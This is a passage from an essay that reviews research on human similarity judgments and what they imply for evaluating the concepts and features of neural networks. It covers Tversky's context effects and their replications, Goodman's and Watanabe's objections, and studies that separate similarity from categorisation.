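Cosine similarity is a worse match for confusions and word associations, which differ by direction. No symmetric measure can reproduce both 17.1% and 12.4% for the same two letters. But a model can produce directional differences without an asymmetric internal measure of similarity. A language model that turns symmetric scores into probabilities over all possible next words will show the leopard effect automatically. Its attention mechanism, which determines how much one word's processing draws on another, also uses one vector for a word when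 it draws on others and a different vector when others draw on it, so the score from "leopard" to "tiger" generally differs from the score in reverse.

Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, nevertheless built the contrast model directly into networks. The obstacle was that training requires smooth changes, whereas an item either has an attribute or lacks it. They represented each attribute as a learned direction, which makes it a feature in the interpretability sense. An item has the attribute if its dot product with that direction is positive, and the size of the dot product measures how much of it the item has. The salience of the shared attributes is then

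$$f(A\cap B)=\sum_{k}\Psi(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{f}_k,\ \mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{f}_k)$$

The sum covers the directions **f**ₖ for which both dot products are positive, and Ψ combines the two values, for example by multiplying them. Similar sums measure the attributes that only one item has. Training can then adjust the attributes along with *θ*, *α* and *β*.

They used this to replace the final layer of ResNet-50, an image network. That layer normally compares an image with a learned prototype of each class by dot product. With the rest of the network frozen, accuracy at identifying bird species rose from 36.0% to 44.9%, although the new layer also had more parameters. When they trained the whole pretrained network, accuracy was almost the same with the new layer (83.7%) as with the original (83.6%). In GPT-2, a small language model, trained from scratch, the change reduced perplexity, a measure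 of how poorly a model predicts text, by 7.5% with 34.8% fewer parameters. In one setup that started from pretrained weights, perplexity rose slightly.

After training, *α* was larger than *β*, so an image's own distinctive attributes counted for more than the prototype's. Doumbouya and colleagues interpret this as agreeing with Tversky. But training set the weights to improve classification and word prediction, and these experiments didn't compare the networks with human similarity ratings. The results are evidence that the formula makes a useful layer, but they aren't evidence that people compare things this way.

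A similarity measure can depend on the order of comparison even without unequal weights. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026), a framework for comparing documents, uses a symmetric function to compare what remains after conditioning on one of the documents. Different content remains when the documents swap roles, so the result can change.

In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) also used Tversky's result as a standard for language models. They gave the 21 country pairs to eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, using three wordings and four levels of randomness, for a total of 96 combinations. A combination counted as human-like if it showed a significant asymmetry when the two orders were in separate prompts but not when both were in the same prompt. They report nine such combinations, though their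 table lists only eight. About five of 96 tests would be significant by chance alone.

Both parts of this standard are doubtful. Uprety and colleagues assumed that people who see both orders would give the same rating twice, but Aguilar and Medin, and later Bowdle and Medin, found an asymmetry with this design. When separate groups see the two orders, the best evidence is that their ratings barely differ. The standard classed models that gave the same rating in either order as unlike people, although these models matched the 3,549 people in the larger study better than the models that passed.

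## How much does a judgment depend on context?

Cosine similarity depends only on the two items compared, so a model gives Austria and Sweden the same score whatever other countries are on the list. Tversky argued that people's judgments also depend on the other items present, because those items change which attributes people notice.

### Tversky's diagnosticity principle

Tversky thought that an attribute's influence on similarity depends on its intensity, such as the brightness of a light, and its diagnostic value, meaning how useful it is for sorting the items at hand. For example, being real is no help in sorting a list of actual animals, but it becomes useful if the list also includes a centaur and a mermaid. He proposed that people sort a set into groups and give more weight to the attributes behind the grouping, so that items sharing those attributes then seem more alike. He called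 this the diagnosticity principle.

He tested it with 20 pairs of country sets, where the two sets in each pair differed in one country. In the best-known example, people first sorted Austria, Sweden, Hungary and either Poland or Norway into two groups of two. When the set included Poland, 60% put Austria with Sweden, which left communist Hungary and Poland together. When it included Norway instead, 96% put Austria with Hungary, which left the Nordic countries, Sweden and Norway, together. Two new groups of 35 people then chose the country most similar to Austria.

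| Chosen as most like Austria | Set with Poland | Set with Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 49% | 14% |
| Hungary | 36% | 60% |
| Poland | 15% | – |
| Norway | – | 26% |

When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell 35 points and Hungary rose 24. The changes in most of the other sets were much smaller, and the average shift across all 20 pairs of sets was 9 points.

Tversky found a larger effect with drawings of faces. Two groups of 50 people chose which of three faces was most like a neutral one. When the choices were one frowning face and two smiling ones, 44% chose the frowning face. When a second frowning face replaced one of the smiling ones, only 12% chose the original frowning face. The share choosing the remaining smiling face rose from 42% to 80%.

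### Substitution

*Comparison and choice* (Medin, Goldstone and Markman, 1995) gives a simpler explanation, taken from research on consumer choice. Similar options compete for the same supporters, as two similar candidates split a vote, which is called a substitution effect. Someone who thinks Austria is most like a Nordic country has to choose Sweden when the third option is Poland, but can choose Norway when Norway replaces Poland. Sweden is then chosen less often, even if nobody has changed their mind about how similar it is to Austria.

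Pooling the votes shows how much substitution could explain. Suppose everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, and everyone who chose Poland would otherwise have chosen Hungary. Sweden's support is then 49% in the first set and 14 + 26 = 40% in the second, while Hungary's is 51% and 60%. The shift shrinks to 9 points. (That it equals the average across the 20 pairs of sets is a coincidence.)

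Medin and colleagues treat these 9 points as a real diagnosticity effect because pooling is a strict test. If some of the people who chose Norway would have chosen Hungary second, pooling removes too much of the effect. But with 35 people in each group, 9 points is about three people, which could easily be chance. In another set of countries, pooling reverses the effect. The share of people who chose England as the country most like Israel fell from 38% to 24% when France replaced Syria, but England and France together got 54%. Tversky and Gati published only an overall score for each of the other 18 pairs, so nobody can pool those votes.

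Pooling weakens the face results less. The two frowning faces together got 20% in the second set, still 24 points down from 44%, which is a bigger shift than chance would readily produce with 50 people in each group.

A better method is to have people rank all three options, then check only whether Sweden ranks above Hungary. Someone who puts Norway first still has to order the other two, so Norway can't draw choices away from Sweden. Medin and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment of this kind with geometric shapes. People ranked the option favoured by the diagnosticity principle above its rival 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if context had no effect.

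### Two preregistered replications

In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) repeated both the face test and the country test, and registered their plans in advance. They ran each test on Dutch students and on American online workers. Participants first chose the most similar option, as in the original experiments, and then ranked all three.

The choices shifted by an average of 4.75 points in the direction Tversky had found. The effect size *d* across the four samples combined was 0.23 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.43). In the rankings, which exclude substitution, it was 0.09 and not distinguishable from zero (−0.07 to 0.25). The table shows how much more often people ranked the favoured option above its rival.

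| Test | Participants | Sample size | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Dutch students | 254 | −2.9 points |
| Faces | American online workers | 202 | 17.5 points |
| Countries | Dutch students | 198 | −1.2 points |
| Countries | American online workers | 201 | 1.2 points |

For countries, this is good evidence that any diagnosticity effect is small. The spread of results across the country sets implies 95% intervals of roughly −4 to 2 points for the Dutch sample and −2 to 4 for the American one. In separate samples, the third country changed how people grouped the others in nearly every set, as Tversky had predicted, so the sorting step doesn't explain the failure. The new grouping didn't carry over to the rankings.

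The evidence for faces is less clear. Evers and Lakens could not explain the large effect in one sample and suggest that it may be a false positive. They also suggest that diagnosticity might work only for attributes people can see, such as a smile, and not for knowledge about countries. But the Dutch students saw the same faces and showed no effect. With the two face samples combined, 41% of people ranked the frowning face higher in the set that should favour it, compared with 35% in the other set, a difference well within chance. Evers and Lakens also reanalysed an earlier face experiment with 60 Chinese and 65 Australian participants, and found no significant shift even in choices. FORRT's atlas of replications records the outcome for Tversky's paper as "mixed", which seems fair for the faces but too favourable for the countries.

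*Similarity in context* (Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, 1997) had already limited substitution in a different way, by making the third option so unlike the target that fewer than 1% of choices went to it. In two experiments with 88 and 62 students, the third option still changed the choice between the other two, but only by about 1 to 2.5 points. Tversky's explanation predicts that options people would group apart from the target will lose choices, but they gained slightly. Goldstone and colleagues suggest that people instead give more weight to whichever dimension varies most within the set. The explanation matters less than how little context changed the answers.

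### Attraction

A third option can also help the option it resembles, which is the opposite of what Tversky found. In consumer research on this attraction effect, adding a product that is like one option but slightly worse makes people more likely to choose the better of the two, perhaps because its advantage over the worse product gives them a reason to choose it.

*Context effects in similarity judgments* (Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the diagnosticity effect has been hard to replicate because attraction competes with it. In the first experiment, 210 people chose which of three spirals was most like a target spiral. Two differed from the target by the same amount, one larger and one smaller, and the researchers varied the size of the third. When the third spiral matched the target about as well as the one it resembled, people chose the spiral on the other side of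 the target more often. When it was a clearly worse match, they chose the one it resembled more often. A second experiment with lines gave the same pattern when the third line was longer than the target, but not when it was shorter.

Substitution can't explain the attraction half of this result, because a new competitor can only take choices away from the existing options. But it can explain the other half, which Yearsley and colleagues call diagnosticity, because participants chose among the options and didn't rank them. The experiments are therefore better evidence for attraction than for diagnosticity. The two effects also probably didn't cancel out in Evers and Lakens's country test. If they had, some country sets should have shown a positive effect in both samples and others a negative effect in both, but the results for individual sets didn't match between the Dutch and American participants.

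### The extension effect

The other pairs that people rate in a session are also part of the context. Tversky predicted that two European countries would seem more alike in a list that also included South American countries, and he called this the extension effect. When every country on the list is European, people should ignore that shared feature because it doesn't distinguish any of them. In a mixed list it separates some countries from others, so people should give it more weight.

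Sjöberg found that people rated string instruments as more similar to one another when the set also included a clarinet. This could be a result of how people use rating scales. If they try to keep their average rating about the same, adding dissimilar pairs will push up their ratings of the other pairs. Nosofsky and Osth had this problem in mind when they left out pairs from different categories.

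Tversky's test avoided it by using only pairs of neighbouring countries on the same continent. Two groups each rated eight pairs from a single continent, and two other groups rated mixed lists with four pairs from each continent. Each group had 30 to 36 people. As predicted, the same pairs received higher average ratings in the mixed lists. But the result is borderline. Tversky reports *t*(15) = 2.11 as significant at the 5% level, but the usual two-sided threshold is 2.13. The extension effect is plausible, but this single experiment isn't enough to establish it.

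### More similar and more different

The question itself can change how much weight people give to shared and distinctive attributes. In the contrast model, this explains why most people found the two Germanys both more similar and more different than Ceylon and Nepal. To use invented numbers, suppose the Germanys' shared and distinctive attributes each have a salience of 8, while both figures are 4 for Ceylon and Nepal, which the participants knew less about. If shared attributes count double in judgments of similarity, the Germanys score 2(8) − 8 = 8 and the other pair scores 4. If shared attributes count half in judgments of difference, the Germanys score 8 − 0.5(8) = 4 and the other pair scores 2.

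The Germanys were the well-known pair in one of 20 comparisons, each between a well-known pair and a less familiar one. If similarity and difference were exact opposites, the percentage of people choosing the well-known pair as more similar and the percentage choosing it as more different would add up to 100. The sum averaged 113.5, with 30 people in each task, so the effect extends beyond the Germanys but is usually modest. Ordinary ratings of similarity and difference are close to opposites. When Tversky had people rate 21 pairs of countries, the two sets of ratings correlated at −0.98.

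*Similarity involving attributes and relations* found the same kind of reversal with different material. People saw a standard and two options, one that shared its attributes and one that shared its relations. A relation holds between parts of an item, as when one shape sits above another. People tended to pick the option with the same relations when asked which was more similar to the standard, and also when asked which was more different from it. The reversal appeared in two quite different experiments, so it is one of the better supported context effects.

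In the odd-one-out task, the instructions ask for the item that is least like the others, which may lead people to attend more to differences. If so, asking the same people for the two most similar items could produce different answers. The model that Hebart and colleagues fitted to the THINGS choices, however, assumes that people find the most similar pair and reject the remaining item.

### Intransitive choices

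If each item has a fixed similarity to a standard, people's choices should be transitive. Someone who chooses B over A as more similar to the standard, and C over B, should also choose C over A. Goldstone and colleagues tested this with 58 students and wedge-like shapes that varied in angle, size and colour. The table shows how many steps each shape was from the standard on each dimension.

| Shape | Angle | Size | Colour |
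|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

All three shapes are six steps from the standard in total, adding up the differences in angle, colour and size. Participants saw the standard with two of the shapes at a time. A participant who decides by the dimension on which the two shapes differ most will choose B over A because of its angle, C over B because of its colour, and A over C because of its size, so the choices form a circle. A participant who instead counts the dimensions on which each shape is closer to the standard will make the opposite choice in every pair, which also forms a circle.

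Participants followed the largest difference in 61% of their choices, and 33 of the 58 made circular choices overall, compared with about a quarter expected by chance. A stricter statistical test found significant violations of transitivity in 22 participants. No model that gives each shape one fixed similarity to the standard can reproduce circular choices.

But Goldstone and colleagues found intransitive choices only after using the first 144 trials to adjust the shapes for each person until the three dimensions mattered about equally. They found none in pilot tests without this adjustment. Medin and colleagues had described what appears to be the same experiment two years earlier, so the two papers shouldn't be counted as separate findings. The experiment shows that people can make intransitive similarity choices, but the dimensions of ordinary items will rarely be so evenly balanced.

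### Attributes that go unnoticed

People may also ignore an attribute when nothing draws their attention to it. Goldstone and colleagues had students rate the similarity of shapes. In one example, curves A and B had different orientations but equally thick lines, and curve C was the same as B except that its line was slightly thicker. A should be more similar to B than to C, because A and B have the same line thickness.

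When all three shapes were on the screen, students rated A and B as more similar than A and C, with averages of 274 and 224 on a 550-point scale. When they saw one pair at a time, the averages were 265 and 259, too close to tell apart. People who see only A and B probably don't think of line thickness as something that could differ, so they don't count it as a similarity. A second experiment, in which students first listed what the shapes had in common, produced a similar contrast, with averages of 278 and 232 when all three shapes were present and 269 and 283 when students saw one pair at a time. The reversal in the last two figures was not statistically significant. Because the effect appeared in both experiments, with 98 and 108 students, it has firmer support than the intransitive choices. However, both experiments came from the same laboratory and used shapes designed to produce the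 effect.

Words can show a similar effect. Goldstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who rated only sunrise and sunset judged them less similar than other people judged sunrise and sunbeam. When people compared both words with sunrise at the same time, they judged sunset more similar. People who see only sunrise and sunset probably focus on the opposite times of day. Seeing sunbeam as well makes it easier to notice how much sunrise and sunset share.

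These results matter when researchers decide whether people should rate pairs or compare several items at once, and when they choose distractors for tests of a model's features.

### Context as a change of weights

Context effects don't necessarily rule out treating items as points in a space. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky kept each item's position fixed and let context change the importance of the dimensions. In his model, the distance between items *i* and *j*, and their similarity, are

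$$d_{ij}=\Big(\sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik}-x_{jk}|^{r}\Big)^{1/r},\qquad s_{ij}=e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

Here *x*ᵢₖ is the position of item *i* on dimension *k*, and *w*ₖ is how much people attend to that dimension. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so attending more to one dimension leaves less attention for the others. The exponent *r* is 1 if the differences simply add up and 2 for straight-line distance. The constant *c* determines how quickly similarity falls with distance.

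Suppose countries differ only in politics and region. Austria and Sweden differ by 1 in region alone, and Austria and Hungary differ by 1 in politics alone. Let *r* be 1 and *c* be 2. If politics has a weight of 0.6 and region 0.4, the distance from Austria is 0.4 for Sweden and 0.6 for Hungary, so their similarities to Austria are 0.45 and 0.30. Swapping the weights swaps the similarities, which makes Hungary more similar to Austria than Sweden is, even though the countries' positions on both dimensions stay the same.

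The model can therefore describe a real diagnosticity effect or an extension effect. For the intransitive choices, its weights would have to change with every pair, favouring angle for A and B, colour for B and C, and size for A and C. Goldstone and colleagues propose such a process, in which the weights depend on how much the items differ. Unless a rule like this sets the weights in advance, the model can fit almost any result, so a good fit is weak evidence for it.

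### Choices relative to a context image

In April 2026, Born and colleagues applied this idea to image networks, using one photograph to set the weights for comparing three others. Their data were the odd-one-out triplets made from Roads and Love's screens, each with two chosen photographs, one rejected photograph and the central one as context. For context photograph *q*, the similarity of photographs *i* and *j* is

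$$s_{ij|q}=\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{A}_q\,\mathbf{x}_j$$

where **x**ᵢ and **x**ⱼ are the photographs' embeddings, after a learned adjustment that scales them to length 1. A small network computes the matrix **A**_q from the embedding of the context photograph. If **A**_q is the identity matrix, the formula gives cosine similarity. If it has other positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it weights the dimensions much as Nosofsky's model does. It can also stretch directions that combine several dimensions, whereas Born and colleagues note that human attention is limited to certain fixed dimensions. The model finds the most similar pair and rejects the third photograph.

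In one example, the triplet is a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model groups the canoe with the cart, since both are vehicles, and picks the dog as the odd one out. When the context is a photograph of a deer, it groups the dog with the cart, since both involve animals, and picks the canoe, which matches the human choice.

Born and colleagues trained the model on about a million triplets and tested it on 125,710 others. They used embeddings from three image networks, each in its original form and in a version already adjusted to match human similarity judgments. For the adjusted version of DINOv2, accuracy was 57.7% before further training, 59.8% after further training without context and 68.7% after further training with context. Across all six sets of embeddings, training with context was about 8 to 9 points more accurate than the same training without it, a relative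 gain of 11–17%.

This is a large gain in human alignment, but it doesn't show that context changed how similar people found the photographs. Roads and Love's participants picked the photographs most like the central one, not an odd one out, so the "odd" photograph in each triplet is one they had found less like the context. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen photographs are more like each other than like the rejected one, which participants never said.

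A model could therefore do well by using fixed similarities to find the photograph least like the context. The canoe, for instance, is the least like a deer. The new model can learn something close to this rule. If **q** is the context photograph's embedding and **A**_q is **qq**ᵀ, the formula becomes

$$s_{ij|q}=(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i)(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)$$

If the three photographs' similarities to the context are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the products for the three pairs are 0.56, 0.16 and 0.14, so the model rejects the third photograph, which is least like the context. The models without context can't use this rule because they never receive the central photograph. Some or even most of the gain may come from giving the model the photograph that people were asked about. Comparing this model with one that applies the same rule using ordinary cosine similarity would show how much.

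The data also make it hard to tell how much models could still improve. Only one person answered each screen, so Born and colleagues estimated the best possible accuracy by grouping triplets whose photographs came from the same categories and treating them as repeats. For each group, they took the share of people who gave the most common answer. This estimate is too high when a group has few answers. If two people chose at random among three photographs, the estimate would average 67%, although no model could average more than 33%.

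A more direct way to test context would be to ask people which of three photographs is the odd one out while a fourth is in view, then repeat the question with a different fourth photograph. If people ignore the fourth photograph, their answers should change no more often than when they see the same screen twice.

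## Is overall similarity a definite relation, and does it track concepts?

Tversky's best-known context effect was much smaller when other researchers repeated the experiment, so people's similarity judgments may be steadier than he thought. But steady judgments don't establish that two things have a definite degree of similarity that people can be right or wrong about, or that things people find similar fall under the same concept. Anyone who uses similarity judgments to evaluate a model's concepts needs some version of both claims to be true.

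### Goodman's objection

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), Nelson Goodman argued that "*a* is similar to *b*" means very little until the speaker specifies a respect, the aspect in which the two things are similar. He compared similarity to motion, which needs a frame of reference. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, a listener may have no idea what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players.

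The argument starts from the fact that any two things share countless attributes. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin gave the example of a plum and a lawnmower. Both weigh less than 10,000 kg, both weigh less than 10,001 kg, neither can hear well, and so on. They also differ in countless ways. To call two things similar, a speaker therefore has to select some attributes and ignore the rest. For Goodman, the word "similar" was "little more than a blank to be filled", because it adds nothing once the speaker says which attributes the two things share.

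He also thought that people fill the blank differently. Decock and Douven, in *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared*, quote his example of baggage at an airport. A spectator may notice the bags' shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and a passenger about their owner and destination. Each could correctly pick a different pair of bags as the most alike.

### The ugly duckling theorem

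The physicist Satosi Watanabe made a similar point with a theorem. It implies that if every attribute counts equally, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

For example, a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle can form 2⁴ = 16 different classes, including the class of all four and the empty class. If each class counts as an attribute that its members share, then any two of the objects share exactly four attributes, because a class containing both can include or exclude each of the other two.

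| Attributes shared by the red square and the red circle | Attributes shared by the red square and the blue circle |
|---|---|
| Red | Red square or blue circle |
| Red or square | Blue or square |
| Red or round | Red or round |
| Red or blue | Red or blue |

The same holds for every other pair. Four more classes contain only the first object, four contain only the second, and four contain neither. With *n* objects, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes. Any formula that only counts shared and unshared attributes will therefore give every pair the same similarity. This includes Tversky's contrast model if every attribute is equally salient.

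Logic alone doesn't make "square" more basic than "red square or blue circle", even though the second seems contrived because it joins two attributes with "or". If an object is called "matched" when it is a red square or a blue circle, someone who starts with "red" and "matched" can define a square as anything that is either red and matched or blue and unmatched. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe grouped his theorem with Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Both depend on which descriptions a person treats as basic.

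Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, looks for the best way to avoid the conclusion. He argues that it doesn't reliably help to reply, as some philosophers do, that only a few descriptions pick out real attributes. On one influential version of this reply, which allows "red and square" but not "red or square" or "not red", he argues that each object has at most one attribute, so different objects don't resemble each other at all. The argument for the conclusion also works with just four objects, so it doesn't depend on infinity. Blumson's solution is to drop the assumption that similarity depends only on the number of attributes, and to weight each attribute by how natural or important it is.

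Weights do solve the problem. If colours count 3, shapes count 2 and every other attribute counts 1, the red square scores 6 with the red circle, 5 with the blue square and 4 with the blue circle. But if shapes count 3 and colours count 2, the blue square becomes the most similar. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either set of weights. If nature makes some attributes more basic than others, overall similarity could be a definite relation, and people might judge it wrongly. If the weights reflect importance, Goodman can ask whether the pilot or the passenger should set them.

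### How comparison selects respects

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that similarity depends on the respects in which things are compared, but deny that this makes it empty. They argue that comparing two things fixes those respects systematically. They revise Goodman's description of similarity as a chameleon to "two yoked chameleons", because each item limits what people see in the other.

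Their clearest evidence comes from ambiguous drawings. In one, a bump could count as a prong or as part of the base, so the object had either three or four prongs. Twelve students listed its similarities to and differences from a drawing that clearly had three prongs, and 12 others did the same with one that clearly had four. Across 17 drawings of this kind, the descriptions fit the comparison drawing an average of 15.75 times and the other interpretation 4.86 times. The bias appeared even in the lists of differences. But with four unambiguous sets of drawings, students mostly mentioned the features that distinguished the two drawings. The experiment shows that a comparison can settle an ambiguity, but most photographs of everyday objects aren't ambiguous in this way.

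In a second experiment, 36 students listed what pairs of things had in common. They were more likely to say that dogs and cows are both found on farms when asked how similar dogs are to cows than when asked how similar cows are to dogs. When two judges agreed that an attribute suited one item better, it was the item named second 368 times and the item named first 312 times. The difference is slight, and the instructions had told students to consider the second item. Medin and colleagues also noticed 34 ratings that students had crossed out and replaced, 22 of them with higher numbers. This could mean that people find more in common the longer they look, but it could also be chance.

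The result about sunrise, sunset and sunbeam comes from the third experiment, with 63 students. Black and white showed the same pattern. Students rated their similarity at 2.2 out of 9 when they saw the pair alone, but at 4.0 when they compared black with white and red together. Medin and colleagues expected ratings of metaphorical pairs, such as skin and bark, to fall when an ordinary pair, such as skin and hair, appeared alongside. Instead, the metaphorical pairs' average rating barely changed, from 4.4 to 4.5, while that of the ordinary pairs rose from 5.0 to 5.8. Medin and colleagues admit that they hadn't expected this exact pattern, which somewhat weakens their claim that the process is lawful.

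Comparison also makes people look for matching roles. Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner showed people a picture of a woman receiving something and a picture of a woman giving something to a squirrel. They pointed to the woman in the first picture and asked what went with her in the second. People who had just judged how similar the pictures were chose the squirrel, the other recipient, far more often than people who had not.

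Much of Goodman's argument holds despite these results. Two things have no degree of overall similarity until something determines which attributes count and how much, and the experiments confirm that the attributes people count can change with the comparison. Medin and colleagues suggest that people asked "How similar are X and Y?" act as if the question were "How are X and Y similar?" A similarity rating therefore combines a choice of the respect in which to compare two things with a judgment of how similar they are in that respect.

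But Goodman was too quick to call similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". As Medin and colleagues point out, his account leaves out how people combine several attributes into one judgment and why an unspecific comparison is useful. In their example, which they offer as an intuition without data, someone who hears only that quaggas are similar to zebras can guess that quaggas have hooves and expect to discover further likenesses. People also choose similar respects for comparison often enough that average judgments are very stable, as Izydorczyk and Bröder found for mammals.

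A critic could explain that stability without assuming that similarity exists independently of the people judging it. Medin and colleagues describe this explanation as a "hidden contract", in which researchers and participants naturally notice the same attributes, so the researchers design experiments in which the participants agree. This is harmless in a study of people, but in an evaluation of a neural network, it means that a low score may show only that the network weights attributes differently than people do.

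### Attributes identified by similarity

The contrast model calculates similarity from a list of attributes. Shanon, in *On the similarity of features* (1988), objected that people must first judge similarity to identify those attributes. In Shanon's example, which Medin and colleagues repeat, several aunts examine their newborn nephew, and each sees a likeness to one of her own ancestors. The attributes each aunt sees in the baby's face depend on the face she compares it with.

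The same circularity appears in simpler cases. A cherry and a brick are alike partly because both are red, but their shades differ, so calling both "red" already involves judging the shades similar enough. Decock and Douven describe Tversky's account as reducing similarity to identity, since two objects share an attribute when an attribute of one is identical to an attribute of the other. If Shanon is right, the reduction is incomplete, because someone first has to decide that the two reds count as one attribute.

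The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors avoids the circle by taking similarity as basic within separate spaces, such as one for colour and one for shape. The context determines which spaces matter and how to scale distances in them. Decock and Douven think this makes similarity respectable again, and see no reason to prefer Tversky's account just because it explains similarity in other terms. That seems right, but Gärdenfors answers Goodman largely by accepting his demand to specify the respect in which two objects are similar, such as colour or shape, and he relies on context to do so.

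Shanon's objection is less serious for measurements that specify the respect in which things are compared. People asked whether a bird's belly is striped still have to decide whether its markings resemble other stripes closely enough, but they are all making the same comparison. Attribute labels, such as those Klotz and colleagues use to evaluate SAE features, have this advantage over ratings of overall similarity.

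### A coin, a pizza and something in between

Even if everyone agreed on how similar two things are, that might not reveal how people classify them. Many theories of concepts assume that people classify things by similarity, calling something a bird because it is more similar to the birds they know than to members of other categories.

Lance Rips challenged this assumption in 1989. He asked people to imagine an object halfway in size between two categories, one whose size is fixed and one whose size varies. For example, people thought an American quarter was 1 inch across and the smallest pizza 5 inches, so he described a round object 3 inches across. Of the people asked which category the object belonged to, 63% chose the variable one, such as pizza. Of a separate group asked which category it was more similar to, 69% chose the fixed one, such as quarters.

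Thibaut and Dupont, in *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments*, explain why both answers are sensible. The 3-inch object is 2 inches larger than any quarter and 2 inches smaller than the smallest pizzas. Other pizzas are larger still, so the object is closer in size to quarters in general. But it can't be a quarter, because the law fixes a quarter's size.

Suppose quarters average 1 inch in diameter with a standard deviation of 0.01, and pizzas average 12 inches with a standard deviation of 4. A 3-inch object is 2 inches from the average quarter and 9 inches from the average pizza, but that is 200 standard deviations for quarters and only 2.25 for pizzas. The object is therefore more likely to be a pizza, even though its size is closer to the average quarter's.

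Edward Smith and Steven Sloman tried to repeat the result in 1994 and found that it depended on the procedure. They found no split in their first experiment. In their second, they asked people to think aloud, as Rips had, and a smaller split appeared. The split disappeared when they added an attribute typical of the fixed category, such as being silver-coloured.

| Experiment | Description of the object | Said it belonged to the variable category | Said it was more similar to the variable category |
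|---|---|---|---|
| Rips | Size only | 63% | 31% |
| Smith and Sloman, thinking aloud | Size only | 67% | 50% |
| Smith and Sloman, thinking aloud | Size and a typical attribute | 23% | 26% |

Thibaut and Dupont suspected that the oddness of a silver-coloured pizza had affected the answers. If so, the last row is weaker evidence that similarity and classification usually agree outside the laboratory, where objects have many attributes. To avoid this problem, they taught 22 students two categories of invented shapes. The rule depended on whether the four legs at the bottom were grouped as one and three or as two and two, which was hard to see. The top of the shape was much more obvious. Many members of one category had a mushroom-shaped top, and many of the other had an angular one.

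After the students had learned the categories without error, they saw new shapes with the legs of one category and the top of the other. Ten of the 11 students in one group classified these shapes by their legs but judged their similarity by their tops. Only two of the 11 in the other group did so. That group had seen each top once in the "wrong" category during training and may not have noticed which category each top usually went with.

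The split can therefore occur within one person. It is much less clear how common it is for ordinary concepts, because the students received feedback until they had learned a strict rule, and few everyday categories have such a rule.

Rips concluded that similarity and classification are different processes. Thibaut and Dupont think they are the same process working on different attributes. Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, also argue that a single model, based on similarity to remembered examples, can account for such results. These experiments don't settle the disagreement, since a single model can reproduce a split between similarity and classification judgments if it may weight attributes differently in each task. The disagreement matters little for evaluating a network, because on either view a person's similarity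 rating can point to the wrong category.

### Concepts held together by theories

Murphy and Medin proposed in 1985 that people's theories about the world make their concepts coherent. A doctor diagnosing a disease compares a patient's symptoms to those of earlier patients, but also looks for a cause that explains them. In the same way, people may classify a thing under the concept that best explains it. Their theories determine which attributes matter, and this makes the members of a category seem similar. Murphy and Medin concluded that similarity is at least as much a result of a concept's coherence as a cause of it.

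Woo-kyoung Ahn and Martin Dennis later tested one part of this idea. They described a case with three attributes, where the first caused the second and the second caused the third. People compared it with two other cases, one that shared only the original cause and one that shared both effects. When asked which was more similar, 56% chose the case with the same cause, compared with 75% when asked which belonged to the same category. Causes mattered for both judgments, but more for classification.

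Another famous example of similarity diverging from categorization is weaker evidence than it seems. Rips described a bird that looked like an insect after a chemical accident, and people judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Zachary Estes and James Hampton found this pattern only when the same people made both judgments, and then in fewer than 30% of them.

A defender of similarity can reply that a shared cause is a similarity too. Rips thought that admitting such abstract likenesses would leave the similarity theory with no limits, since any theory could then supply whatever likeness was needed. Medin and colleagues answer that the process of comparison still limits which likenesses people find. In their example, one group judged Dobermans to be more like raccoons than like sharks, but another group thought a Doberman more likely to belong with a boar, a lion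 and a shark than with a boar, a lion and a raccoon. Seeing the three fierce animals together presumably made ferocity stand out, though a Doberman and a shark have little else in common.

Part of this dispute is about the word "similarity". If it covers any likeness that a theory makes relevant, members of a category are always similar, but only because the theory has already grouped them. Evaluators work with something narrower, the answers people give when asked how similar things are without being told in what respect. Medin and colleagues concede that if goals, theories and beliefs determine similarity, then these factors are what explain people's concepts.

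A feature in a network can therefore match a human concept even though its examples don't look alike. Suppose one feature responds to coins, banknotes and cheques, and another to coins, buttons and watch batteries. People shown photographs would probably rate the second set as more alike, since everything in it is small and round. An evaluation that scored features by the average similarity of their examples would rank the feature for small round things above the one for money. A better test of whether a feature detects money would be to ask people which of the things it responds to are money.

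## Does matching human similarity show that a model has human-like concepts?

Researchers who compare whole representations check whether a model treats the same items as similar that people do, rather than what any one feature responds to. A high score doesn't by itself show that the model divides the world into human concepts, because very different models can get the same score, and researchers often adjust a model towards the human answers before scoring it.

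### Representational similarity analysis on four items

Suppose people rate how alike a lemon, a banana, a tennis ball and a tennis racket are, from 0 to 10. A researcher computes cosine similarities from a model's embeddings of photographs of the same four things. In this table, the invented ratings are above the diagonal and the model's similarities are below it.

| | Lemon | Banana | Ball | Racket |
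|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | – | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Banana | 0.70 | – | 3 | 2 |
| Ball | 0.80 | 0.40 | – | 7 |
| Racket | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | – |

Each half contains six numbers, one for each pair. The researcher writes out both halves as lists in the same order. Ratings and cosines are on different scales, so the researcher usually then replaces the numbers with ranks.

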